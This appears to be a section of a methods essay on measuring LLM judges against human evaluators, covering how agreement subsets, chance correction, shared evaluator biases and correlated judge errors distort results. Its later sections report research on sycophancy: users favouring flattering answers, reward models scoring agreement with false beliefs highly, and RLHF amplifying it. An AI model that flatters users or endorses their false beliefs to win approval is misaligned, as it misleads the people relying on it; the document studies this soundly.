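In the earlier test with 800 easy items and 200 hard ones, three evaluators each slip on 5% of the easy items and guess on the hard ones. A judge that gets every easy item right and guesses on the hard ones would match the majority on 97% of the unanimous items but only 69% of the others, because most of the others are hard items, on which the judge and the evaluators are all guessing. A fourth person, exactly as careful as the first three, would score 92% and 67%. A drop of about 25 points is therefore no sign of a bad judge, and the useful comparison is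 between the judge's drop and a person's.

### People and machines at each level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues compared people and models in this way on MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs with five human labels each. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled each item 20 times, and the researchers used its most common label. The two alpha columns show how well people agreed with each other and how well the model's most common label agreed with the human majority label.

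| Human votes | Share of items | Alpha, person to person | Alpha, human majority to model majority | Model matches human majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| 5–0 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| 4–1 | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Only three for the majority | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

As in the first section, the overall figures match despite a shortfall on unanimous items and an apparent advantage on contested ones.

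The human figures in the last three rows are almost no evidence about the annotators, because the sorting rule fixes them in advance. In any 4–1 vote, six of the ten pairs of voters agree. If the three possible labels are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and the coefficient is (0.6 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.40. The same calculation gives 1.00 for a 5–0 vote, 0.10 for 3–2 and −0.05 for 3–1–1. These are very close to the published values, and they would be the same if the annotators had labelled at random. The model's labels played no part in the sorting, so the rule does not fix the model's figures.

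The two alpha columns also measure different kinds of agreement, one between individuals and the other between majorities, which are steadier. On the most contested items, each annotator matched the majority 60% of the time and the model did so 61% of the time, so the model had almost no advantage by that measure.

### Why contested items flatter any judge

Elangovan and colleagues simulated a judge that labels at random to show how misleading contested items can be. They gave each artificial item two "human" labels, which either matched or differed, and a third label from the random judge. They then varied the share of items whose human labels matched and measured how well the judge agreed with those labels. When few items matched, the judge appeared to agree with people better than people agreed with each other. As the share rose, its agreement with people fell far below their agreement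 with each other.

If two people disagree on an item with two options, one chose A and the other chose B, so a third label has to match one of them. The random labeler therefore cannot do worse on that item than they did. If the two people match on a share u of items, and A and B are equally common, their chance-corrected agreement is about 2u − 1. The random labeler's chance-corrected agreement with the majority stays around zero, so it scores higher than the two people whenever u is below one half.

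Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Human evaluators agree less often than that on an ambiguous subset because its items were selected for disagreement. After correction for chance, agreement between pairs of evaluators is about −0.33 on items with 2–1 votes and about −0.20 on items with 3–2 votes. A judge that answers at random scores zero, which is higher than both.

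### A fairer comparison with people

The comparison with 1.00 on unanimous items is circular for the same reason. The annotators agree perfectly because the researcher removed every item they disagreed on. Elangovan and colleagues also compare the human majority with a single annotator, which is fairer. But on unanimous items, that agreement is also 1.00 if the annotator's own vote counted toward the majority.

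Sorting the items with each vote left out in turn, as in the previous section, solves this. With five votes, the other four are unanimous on every 5–0 item, but on a 4–1 item only when the dissenting vote is left out, which happens one time in five. On MNLI, that gives 58 + 25/5 = 63 unanimous cases per hundred, and the left-out vote agrees with the other four in 58 of them, or 92%. The model's match rates of 89% on 5–0 items and 78% on 4–1 items give a weighted average of 88% over the same cases. The table gives the results of the same calculation for 3–1 votes and for SNLI, a similar dataset.

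| Dataset | Votes of the other four | Left-out person matches them | Claude 3 Sonnet matches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 4–0 | 92% | 88% |
| MNLI | 3–1 | 76% | 74% |
| SNLI | 4–0 | 91% | 80% |
| SNLI | 3–1 | 79% | 73% |

Measured against an ordinary annotator, the model is slightly behind on both kinds of MNLI item. Its large deficit on clear-cut items shrinks to four points, and its advantage on contested ones disappears. On SNLI, it still falls short by 11 points on clear-cut items and 6 on contested ones. So Elangovan and colleagues are right that clear-cut items can reveal a weakness that doesn't show in the overall figure, but comparing the model with perfect agreement exaggerates that weakness.

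The models in their study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would presumably score higher, but the effect of sorting doesn't depend on the model. In Pochampally's 2026 study, GPT-5.6 Sol also matched the majority far less often on split scenarios than on unanimous ones.

### Failures on items where people agree

On some clear-cut items, the model is plainly wrong. Five annotators agreed that three women walking past a building were travelling by foot, but Llama 3.1 8B answered every time that this couldn't be determined from the text. Other mismatches are weaker evidence of model error. All five annotators accepted that two dogs at the edge of the ocean, with boats in the background, were swimming among the boats. The model again answered that this couldn't be determined, which seems at least as good an answer.

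Asking the model again doesn't remove errors like these. Sonnet labeled each MNLI item 20 times, and those labels agreed at an alpha of 0.93 or higher at every level of human agreement. So when a model gives the same label 20 times, the label may still be wrong, or people may be split on the item.

DICES, a set of chatbot conversations each rated for safety by more than 100 people, provides a stronger test because chance has little effect on the results with so many votes. Llama-3-70B matched the majority on 43% of the items where 40% to 60% of raters agreed, but on only 34% of those where at least 80% agreed. No sorting effect explains why the model did worst where people agreed most. The raters judged safety rather than comparing two responses, but a judge with the wrong standard could fail in the same way on preference items.

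A judge can also have low agreement with people because of how it uses the rating scale. On SummEval, where three experts rated summaries from 1 to 5, Mistral Large's alpha with the experts' median rating for coherence was 0.35 on unanimous items and 0.55 on items where all three gave different ratings. The experts agreed most often on the extreme ratings, but Mistral never gave a 1 and hardly ever a 5, although the experts' median was 5 on more than 24% of the summaries. It still generally ranked better summaries above worse ones, and its rank correlation with the experts was slightly higher on the unanimous items (0.62 against 0.57).

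With preference votes, alpha can also fall to around zero because one model wins nearly every item. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 as a judge matched people on 22 of the 26 unanimous items comparing Alpaca-13B with GPT-3.5, yet alpha was −0.05. On 18 contested items, it matched them on only 12, and alpha was 0.36. GPT-3.5 had won 24 of the 26 unanimous items, so the agreement expected by chance was about 86%. Swapping the labels A and B on a random half of the items would avoid this. Reporting the plain match rate alongside any chance-corrected figure is safest.

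### Judges that name a winner when people are divided

Even a judge that usually agrees with the majority may not show when people disagree about an item. Zhang and colleagues used a standard judging prompt from Chatbot Arena and counted how often the LLM judge picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Human votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-agreement preferences | 73.1% | 64.6% |
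| High-agreement ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Substantially diverging preferences | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was just as decisive when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it was 7 points less decisive on diverging items overall, but not on those where people held strong opposing preferences. The judge named a winner much less often when people agreed on a tie. This is probably because it responds to how different the two responses are, and responses that divide people are often very different. For example, one may be long and the other short, or one may refuse the request.

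Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call diverging items ties, but this is open to question. If 60% of people prefer response B, then "B" correctly identifies the response most people prefer. A tie would suggest that the two responses are equally good, which perhaps few evaluators think. The stronger complaint about judges is that their verdicts on these items consistently favor certain kinds of response, so one defensible policy can score higher than another.

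When one response complied with a contested request and the other refused, the judge chose compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. When both refused, it tended to choose a response that recommended professional help (77% wins, 12% losses) and to reject one that flatly said the model could not comply (22% wins, 71% losses). On underspecified queries, responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, against 6.94 for those that asked the user to clarify. Among the WildBench queries that Zhang and colleagues identified as divisive, the benchmark's judge favoured the complying response in all 21 cases where one response complied and the other refused. A model whose developer wants it to refuse or ask questions in such cases will lose points for doing so.

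Ties that evaluators agree on cause a different problem, because a judge may fail to recognise them. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) collected expert preferences on 654 pairs of web pages, with both pages in a pair built by AI models from the same request. The experts called 109 pairs a tie. GPT-4.1, the best judge at pairwise comparison, matched the experts on 70.3% of all pairs and 83.5% of the pairs with a human winner. These percentages correspond to 460 of 654 pairs and 455 of 545, so GPT-4.1 recognised only 5 of the 109 ties.

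The scoring rule is partly responsible. The judge rated both pages from 1 to 5 on 13 criteria, and the researchers recorded a tie only if the totals differed by at most one point. A wider margin would have produced more ties, but it would also have led to more pairs being recorded as ties when one page should have won.

The treatment of ties can change whether the judge seems better than people. Before Li and colleagues introduced a detailed checklist, two experts who compared 100 pairs agreed on 65.0% of them with ties included and 91.3% without. GPT-4.1 scored 70.3% with ties, which is above the experts' agreement, and 83.5% without, which is below it. The comparison is loose because the judge's score measures how often it matched the final labels, which experts produced with the checklist. Human evaluators matched those labels on 84.6% of all pairs, ties included, well above any judge.

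Showing the judge each pair in both orders and noting where its verdict changes does not seem to be a reliable way to detect close items. GPT-4.1's verdict changed on about 15% of the pairs, but Li and colleagues found that human ties were no more common than human wins among those pairs. Counting every inconsistent verdict as a tie lowered GPT-4.1's agreement from 70.3% to 68.3%.

### What a reward model can learn about disagreement

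The gap between a reward model's scores for two responses might show how much people would agree. In the common Bradley–Terry design, the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers often train such models on majority labels alone, in which a 3–2 vote looks the same as a 5–0 vote.

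Zhang and colleagues tested whether small gaps identify the items that divide people. They measured this by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diverging item as more divisive than a randomly chosen high-agreement item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.400 and 0.494, slightly worse than guessing, and training them on every vote instead of the majority label didn't help. Two much larger published reward models were no better.

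A single score per response cannot distinguish indifference from disagreement well. Equal scores could mean that everyone finds two responses equally good, or that half of the people strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Distributional reward models try to separate these cases by predicting a spread of opinions about each response.

One version that Zhang and colleagues trained predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response. The difference between responses A and B then follows a bell curve centred on the difference between their means. The model converts that curve into predicted votes by counting a difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training moves these predictions toward the evaluators' actual votes.

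Suppose A and B have the same mean. If both standard deviations are 0.2 and the two opinions are independent, the model predicts 92% ties. If both are 1.5, it predicts 19% ties, with 24% of people strongly preferring A and 24% strongly preferring B. An ordinary reward model would give the two responses equal scores in both cases. Zhang and colleagues flag divisive items by subtracting a multiple of the two standard deviations from the distance between the means, where a low result suggests disagreement.

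This version reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it picked the preferred response about as accurately as the ordinary models. The version used on WildBench, which flags responses likely to receive both 1s and 5s, reached an AUROC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy.

Even 0.648 is a weak signal. If the model's divisiveness scores for diverging and high-agreement items follow bell curves of the same width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 20% of the high-agreement items would catch about 38% of the diverging ones. In a test with 150 diverging items and 850 high-agreement ones, that cut-off would flag 227 items, of which only 57 would be diverging. That may be good enough for choosing which items need more human votes, but not for replacing the votes.

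### Correlations and score margins

Jiang and colleagues tested whether models' scores track average human opinion less well when people disagree. They had 25 people rate each response and compared the average rating with scores from six reward models, scores from four LLM judges, and the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the text. All three correlated less strongly with the average rating on responses that people disagreed about, and also on responses of similar average quality.

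The correlation between a judge's scores and human preferences tends to fall when the items are more alike, even if the judge is just as accurate. Suppose a judge's score equals the average human preference plus random error, and the preferences and the error each have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is 0.71. In a subset where average human preferences vary only half as much, the same judge with the same error has a correlation of 0.45. Pairs on which people split evenly have average preferences near zero almost by definition, so those averages also vary less. Lower correlation on disputed items is therefore weak evidence that the models handle disagreement badly. Comparing the judge's average error in the two subsets would be more informative.

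Score gaps can still be useful when the task has a clearer standard. In *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), AI agents rebuilt scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. GPT-5.4 scored each slide out of 100, and people compared slides in pairs. The table covers the 2,990 human votes that named a winner.

| Gap between the judge's scores | Human votes | Judge matches, one scoring run | Judge matches, average of three runs |
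|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 306 | 47% | 53% |
| 2 to under 5 | 610 | 58% | 61% |
| 5 to under 10 | 816 | 70% | 76% |
| 10 or more | 1,258 | 87% | 91% |

The vote counts are for the single run. A gap of 10 points or more predicts fairly reliably which slide a person would choose. A gap under 2 points does not predict the choice at all, so Fan and colleagues treat it as a tie.

This is consistent with the poor AUROC results. A slide has to resemble a given figure, so a large gap usually means that one slide has more errors, which people can see too. In open-ended conversation, a large gap may reflect a difference in length or tone that people judge in opposite ways. The table also sorts by the judge's confidence rather than by human agreement, so the bottom row is not a clear-cut subset in the sense used here. Checking whether people were unanimous when the gap was large would require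 several votes on each pair.

### Does human agreement set a ceiling?

In that study, GPT-5.4 matched individual human votes 72% of the time, while two people who judged the same pair agreed 59% of the time. GPT-5.4's figure excludes ties; with ties counted, it fell to between 51% and 53%. The human figure comes from 154 pairs, and Fan and colleagues don't state whether it excludes ties. Still, a judge can match individual votes more often than two people agree with each other, as the invented case in the first section showed.

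Let s be the share of the evaluator pool that prefers an item's more popular response. Two random people agree if both choose that response or both choose the other, which has probability s² + (1 − s)². A judge that always picks the more popular response agrees with a random person with probability s. The judge's rate is higher by (1 − s)(2s − 1), which is positive for any share between 50% and 100%, because people sometimes pick the less popular response and the judge never does. If s is 80% on every item, two people agree 68% of the time, while the judge agrees with one person 80% of the time and with the majority of three people 90% of the time.

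Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) reached the same conclusion through simulations in *Inter-Annotator Agreement Is Not the Ceiling of Machine Learning Performance*. Their models could score higher than the level of agreement between annotators, even when the annotators were noisy and applied different standards, as long as the model suited the task.

How far above human agreement a judge can go depends on how opinion varies between items. Two very different situations would produce the 71.4% agreement that Lv and colleagues treated as an upper bound for their own system:

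| | Match with one expert, best possible judge | Match with the majority of three, best possible judge | Unanimous votes with three experts | Unanimous votes with five experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% of pairs are obvious and the rest are coin flips | 71% | 71% | 57% | 46% |
| Every pair has 83% of experts on one side | 83% | 92% | 57% | 39% |

If every pair is either obvious or a coin flip, Lv and colleagues are right. No judge can predict a coin flip better than chance, so the limit is 71%, and their system is within 6 points of it. If every pair instead has a modest but real favourite, the limit is 92%, and the system has missed most of what it could have learned. Assuming independent votes and no ties, the true limit lies between these two extremes.

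Three votes per pair aren't enough to distinguish the two situations, because the expected share of pairs with unanimous votes is 57% in both. (Lv and colleagues observed 57.8%.) With five votes, the expected shares differ by 7 percentage points, so researchers who want to know how much a judge could improve could collect two more votes on a random sample of items. A few hundred items would give only a rough answer, but about a thousand would separate the extremes clearly.

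## How evaluators who share a bias make wrong verdicts look clear-cut

Collecting more votes on an item gives a better estimate of how much a pool of evaluators agrees, but it cannot show whether the pool is right. Suppose one response confidently gives the wrong date for a historical event and another hesitantly gives the right one. If no evaluator knows the date or looks it up, all of them may prefer the confident response. A unanimity rule will then classify the item as clear-cut and record the wrong winner.

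### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what the researcher wants to measure. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They argue that agreement is one useful sign of reliability but should not be treated as evidence of validity. Annotators can agree because they misread a concept in the same way or start from the same wrong assumption.

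Whether a preference vote is valid depends on what it is meant to measure. A unanimous vote for the response with the wrong date may still be a good guide to which response people like, even though it is a poor guide to which is more accurate.

Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing. If two evaluators each choose correctly 80% of the time between two options, and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of items and are both wrong on 4%, so about 6% of their agreed verdicts are wrong. Two evaluators who always give the wrong answer have perfect agreement, even after correction for chance.

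They also describe a real case in which annotators marked the names in a collection of texts. The annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed on wrong answers more often than independent errors would predict.

### Where shared errors end up

When evaluators make errors independently, their votes split, so most of these errors end up in the ambiguous subset. A shared bias leads them to agree on the wrong response, which puts the item in the clear-cut subset. For example, an invented test has 1,000 items, each with one better response. On 900 ordinary items, each evaluator independently picks the better response 80% of the time. The other 100 are trap items, on which a misleading feature such as a confident tone leads 90% of the evaluators to prefer the worse response.

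With three evaluators, the majority picks the worse response on about 94 ordinary items and 97 trap items. If only unanimous items count as clear-cut, the clear-cut subset contains 7 of the ordinary errors and 73 of the trap errors. A researcher who rechecked only the ambiguous items would therefore find most of the independent errors but miss three quarters of the shared ones.

| Evaluators, all in agreement | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts on ordinary items | Wrong verdicts on trap items | Share of clear-cut verdicts that are wrong |
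|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 461 | 7 | 73 | 15% |
| 5 | 295 | Under 1 | 59 | 17% |
| 9 | 121 | 0 | 39 | 24% |

Adding evaluators removes almost all the independent errors from the clear-cut subset, but the share of wrong verdicts in it still rises. The pool agrees more on the trap items (90%) than on the ordinary ones (80%), so trap items drop out more slowly as the panel grows. If evaluators were right on 95% of ordinary items, the share of wrong verdicts would fall, but only from 9% with three evaluators to 6% with nine.

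Switching from unanimity to a simple majority doesn't help either. The chance that the majority picks the worse response on a trap item rises from 97.2% with three evaluators to 99.9% with nine.

### A group missing from the pool

Evaluators can also agree because the pool leaves out the people who would have disagreed. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users prefer response B and 20% prefer response A. Three users drawn at random will be unanimous with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, and five with probability 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ = 0.33. But if the 20% are beginners who want technical terms explained, and the researcher recruits only specialists, all of whom prefer B, then panels of any size will be unanimous.

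If a share m of the pool holds the minority preference, a panel of k evaluators is unanimous with probability (1 − m)^k + m^k.

| Share of the pool that prefers A | 3 evaluators | 5 evaluators | 9 evaluators | 25 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as among users | 52% | 33% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 39% | 7% |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 63% | 28% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the pool contains even a few beginners, a large panel will usually include one, and the item will fail a unanimity rule. When it contains none, more votes from the same pool make no difference. The expected squared error of the panel's vote share, as an estimate of the share of users who prefer B, is

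(pool share − user share)² + pool share × (1 − pool share) / k

Only the second term shrinks as k grows. If 95% of the pool prefers B, the first term corresponds to a fixed error of 15 percentage points, while the typical sampling error falls from 13 points with three evaluators to 4 with 25. If the whole pool prefers B, the fixed error is 20 points and the sampling error is zero. The votes then look perfectly precise, and nothing in them shows that a group is missing.

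In this example the specialists still pick the response that most users prefer, so they are wrong only about how clear the preference is. They would also pick the wrong winner if the group missing from the panel were a majority. For example, if specialists made up 30% of users and everyone else preferred A, a panel of specialists would unanimously choose the less popular response.

### When experts and crowdworkers each agree

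Votes from a second pool can reveal such a conflict. MultiPref's creators assumed that judgments would not vary among its experts or among its crowdworkers. On the 2,885 items in Jha's main analysis, the two experts agreed with each other, as did the two crowdworkers. A researcher who had hired only one of these pairs would have called every item clear-cut.

The two pools nevertheless gave different labels on 23.6% of the items, or about 680. These include the 9.2% on which they chose opposite winners. On the other 14.4%, one pool agreed on a winner and the other agreed on a tie.

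MT-Bench shows a similar pattern in a different comparison. Some of its items have votes from both the benchmark's authors and experts they recruited. For the 246 items where each group was unanimous within itself, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

Two votes per pool are too few to show that these conflicts come from lasting differences between the pools. Suppose everyone in both pools had the same 80% chance of preferring B on every item, with no ties. Among the items on which both pairs were unanimous, the pairs would name opposite winners at a rate of

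2 × 0.8² × 0.2² / (0.8² + 0.2²)² = 11%

Two pools with identical opinions could therefore produce a figure like 9.2%. With five votes per pool, the same calculation gives 0.2%, so a reversal rate of 9% would be strong evidence that the pools differ. Jha calls 9.2% a floor because the unanimous items are probably the easier ones. It is a reasonable floor for how often two-person panels conflict across the whole dataset, but not for how often experts and crowdworkers really hold opposite preferences.

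The conflicts did not change the ranking of models on either dataset. But switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates on MultiPref by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. Jha calculates from these shifts that any two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of switching ranks when the evaluator pool changes.

Four of the five gaps between neighbouring models were smaller than that. The closest pair had a 38% chance of swapping but didn't. With twenty models spread evenly over the same range, the chance that at least one would change rank is over 99.9%. Real leaderboards bunch models more tightly, which would make a change even more likely, although the estimate is based on the shifts of only six models. A stable ranking is also weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. The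 errors don't cancel when a developer trains a reward model on the verdicts or uses them to test a judge.

Jha measured the effect on judges with three open-weight models. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts'.

| LLM judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
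| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

These figures cover only the items on which a judge gave the same verdict after the two responses swapped places. Under the estimator Jha chose in advance, which uses all the items, the gaps shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points and two of the three confidence intervals reached zero, though the gaps were all in the same direction. A developer could therefore report slightly better results for a judge by validating it against crowdworkers.

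Jha first suspected that noisy labels explained the gap. If they did, more consistent judges should have had larger gaps, but they had smaller ones. Another possible explanation is that the models absorbed crowdworkers' preferences during their own training, but Jha has not tested this.

None of this shows which pool is right. Experts are more likely to notice a false claim in their own field, while crowdworkers' preferences about tone and length may be closer to those of ordinary users.

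### Errors and leanings that many evaluators share

Researchers need an independent check on the responses to find out whether evaluators share a bias. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, using Wikipedia or Google to check claims. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of the responses themselves.

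| Hidden instruction to the model | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Researchers found the most errors in assertive responses, while crowdworkers found the fewest there. If the researchers were right and the crowdworkers raised no false alarms, a crowdworker caught about 57% of the errors in cautious responses but only 9% of those in assertive ones. At those rates, three crowdworkers working independently would all miss an error 8% of the time in a cautious response and 75% of the time in an assertive one.

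The researchers' figures are imprecise because they checked only about 60 responses per instruction for each type of error. They also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers' figures move in the opposite direction from the researchers', which careless clicking would not explain.

More assertive responses were also rated higher for overall quality (correlation 0.68). The correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, because good responses may sound more assertive. But in a preference test, evaluators who overlook an error in a confident response have no reason to vote against that response.

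Instructions can also create a shared bias. In the same study, people who had just checked responses for a list of errors gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with those errors than did the scores of people who had never seen the list. Evaluators who all work from the same list will tend to reward the same things.

People also like responses that take their side. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own prompts. They scored each response on 29 properties, such as friendliness and freedom from errors, using GPT-4-Turbo for all but length, and estimated how much each property raised the chance of winning. When a query expressed an opinion, users favoured support for that opinion more than any other property. Users also disliked responses that admitted limits.

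Severe errors had only a modest effect on users' votes. With everything else equal, human voters chose the response with fewer severe errors 63% of the time, while GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the judge, chose it 76% of the time. The second figure probably overstates GPT-4-Turbo's sensitivity to severe errors, because the same model had also identified them.

An average of 63% could produce few or many wrong clear-cut verdicts, depending on whether voters err on the same items. If each of three evaluators independently had a 37% chance of choosing the response with more severe errors, all three would choose it on about 5% of items. If they instead all overlooked the errors on the same 37% of items, all three would be wrong on every one of those items. Chatbot Arena normally collects one vote per item, so its data can't distinguish between these cases.

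Experiments suggest that a preference for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter or agree with its user, is common but far from universal. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses 9% higher than that of non-sycophantic ones, and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. People also seem to want only a limited amount of flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings improved as responses moved from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when responses became openly sycophantic.

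If 54.6% of people prefer the sycophantic system, three people drawn at random would all choose it only 16% of the time. A unanimous wrong verdict is more likely when the evaluators share the user's opinion. If a query asks for confirmation that a policy has failed, a panel of people who all think so may unanimously prefer the response that agrees. A politically mixed panel would be more likely to split, which would put the item in the ambiguous subset.

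### What models learn from a shared bias

A model trained on biased votes can also score well by learning the bias. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed this with simulated data for which they knew the true labels. They created 3,000 items, each with one of five labels and a feature that helped predict the label. They then corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, trained a neural network on 2,000 items, and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of corruption, with kappa between 0 and 1.

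When the mistakes were random, the network did better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. The mistakes had no pattern for it to learn, so it often gave the right answer where the simulated annotator had been wrong.

The result changed when the simulated annotators overused one label. The network learned to overuse it too, and some of its wrong answers were scored as correct because they matched the corrupted test labels. At low kappas, this made the network look better than it was. The kappa needed to prevent this depended on how well the feature predicted the true label. When the relationship was very strong, the inflated scores disappeared above a kappa of about 0.55. When it was moderate or strong, they still occurred at kappas between 0.67 and 0.8, which researchers commonly tolerate. When it was weak, they could persist above 0.8.

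The same could happen with a reward model. If evaluators tend to choose the longer response regardless of quality, the model can learn the same tendency and then match new votes from the same pool. A bias that affects all evaluators on the same items is even harder to detect than the one in the simulation, because it doesn't lower kappa.

Training a chatbot against such a reward model can then make the bias stronger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes responses that endorse a user's false belief more common when those responses are over-represented among the ones the reward model scores highly. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreeing with the user above correcting them, and this changed the trained model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

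Keeping only clear-cut items can strengthen the effect of a shared bias. Suppose responses that agree with the user win 60% of votes against responses that correct the user, and the items are otherwise alike. On items where three evaluators are unanimous, the agreeing response wins 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 77% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, so it triples, from 0.41 to 1.22.

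In the simplest version of Shapira and colleagues' model, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing response by e^(β × reward difference), where β measures how strongly training optimizes for the reward. If a model originally agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time and β is 2, training on all the votes raises this to 36%, and training on only the unanimous items raises it to 74%. Filtering for unanimous items enlarges evaluators' sound preferences in the same way, so a developer could offset the effect with a smaller β, but the filter does not separate sound preferences from biased ones.

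### Agreement among LLM judges

Some researchers replace human panels with several LLM judges and treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. This reasoning goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Under the theorem, if each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether LLM judges err independently. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority of 100 human annotators. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and disagreed with the human majority on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

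Kohli summarises the dependence as an effective number of votes, k / [1 + (k − 1)φ], where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 give 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with this correlation cannot raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped, since errors were almost as strongly correlated across model families as within them.

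The nine judges also provided only about two effective votes on a set of 1,000 preference items with known answers. The panel got 92.7% of them right, while its best single member got 95.5%. Some of the apparent errors on MNLI may be pairs that people disagreed on, but the preference result doesn't depend on a human majority.

Judges can also agree on a standard that people do not share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two raters' scores.

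| Criterion | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but they agreed much less with people. The gap was smaller for task quality, which raters could check against explicit requirements. Averaging more judges didn't close the gap, because the average moved toward what the judges had in common.

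A clearer scoring guide can raise agreement among evaluators without fixing a bias they share. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges from three providers score news summaries. They split the scoring guide into separate criteria, found the ones on which the judges disagreed most, and had a language model rewrite those criteria without seeing any human ratings. Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). The judges' agreement with expert ratings, measured by a rank correlation, changed by −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021).

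Rewriting an equal number of other criteria left alpha almost unchanged, so the gain came from targeting the disputed ones. Han and Kim suggest that the rewriting led the judges to adopt the same reading of an unclear criterion, but not necessarily the experts' reading. On two other datasets, of medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the procedure had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. For the summaries, the confidence interval includes both a small improvement and a small decline in agreement with experts, so the experiment doesn't prove that it stayed the same.

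### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement is strong evidence when the conditions of the jury theorem hold. If the two responses are equally likely to be the better one, and each evaluator independently recognises it with probability a, a unanimous verdict from k evaluators is correct with probability

a^k / [a^k + (1 − a)^k]

If evaluators err independently and each is right 70% of the time (a = 0.7), a unanimous verdict is correct 93% of the time with three evaluators and 99% with five. With a = 0.6, the figures are 77% and 88%. Dismissing every unanimous vote because bias is possible would therefore discard useful information.

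Independence is most plausible when mistakes are slips, such as a wrong click or a skipped paragraph, and evaluators vote without seeing each other's choices. A misleading feature that every evaluator sees makes it least plausible. Evaluators are likely to do better than chance if they can check the answer, for example by running code or comparing a summary with its source, but they may do worse on a confidently worded claim outside their knowledge. Shared bias can also be small. In their study of word meanings, Passonneau and Carpenter estimated that most annotators were only slightly biased toward a word's common senses.

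The conditions have to hold for each kind of item, so good average accuracy is not enough. In the invented test with 100 trap items, evaluators are right 73% of the time on average. With that average, the formula predicts that 95% of unanimous verdicts from three evaluators will be correct, but the true figure is 85%. For nine evaluators, it predicts more than 99.9%, but the true figure is 76%.

When a vote is purely about taste, there may be nothing to measure beyond what people prefer. If nine in ten users prefer one birthday poem to another, no fact could make them wrong. Agreement then measures how widely people share a preference, provided the evaluators are a fair sample of the people whose taste matters.

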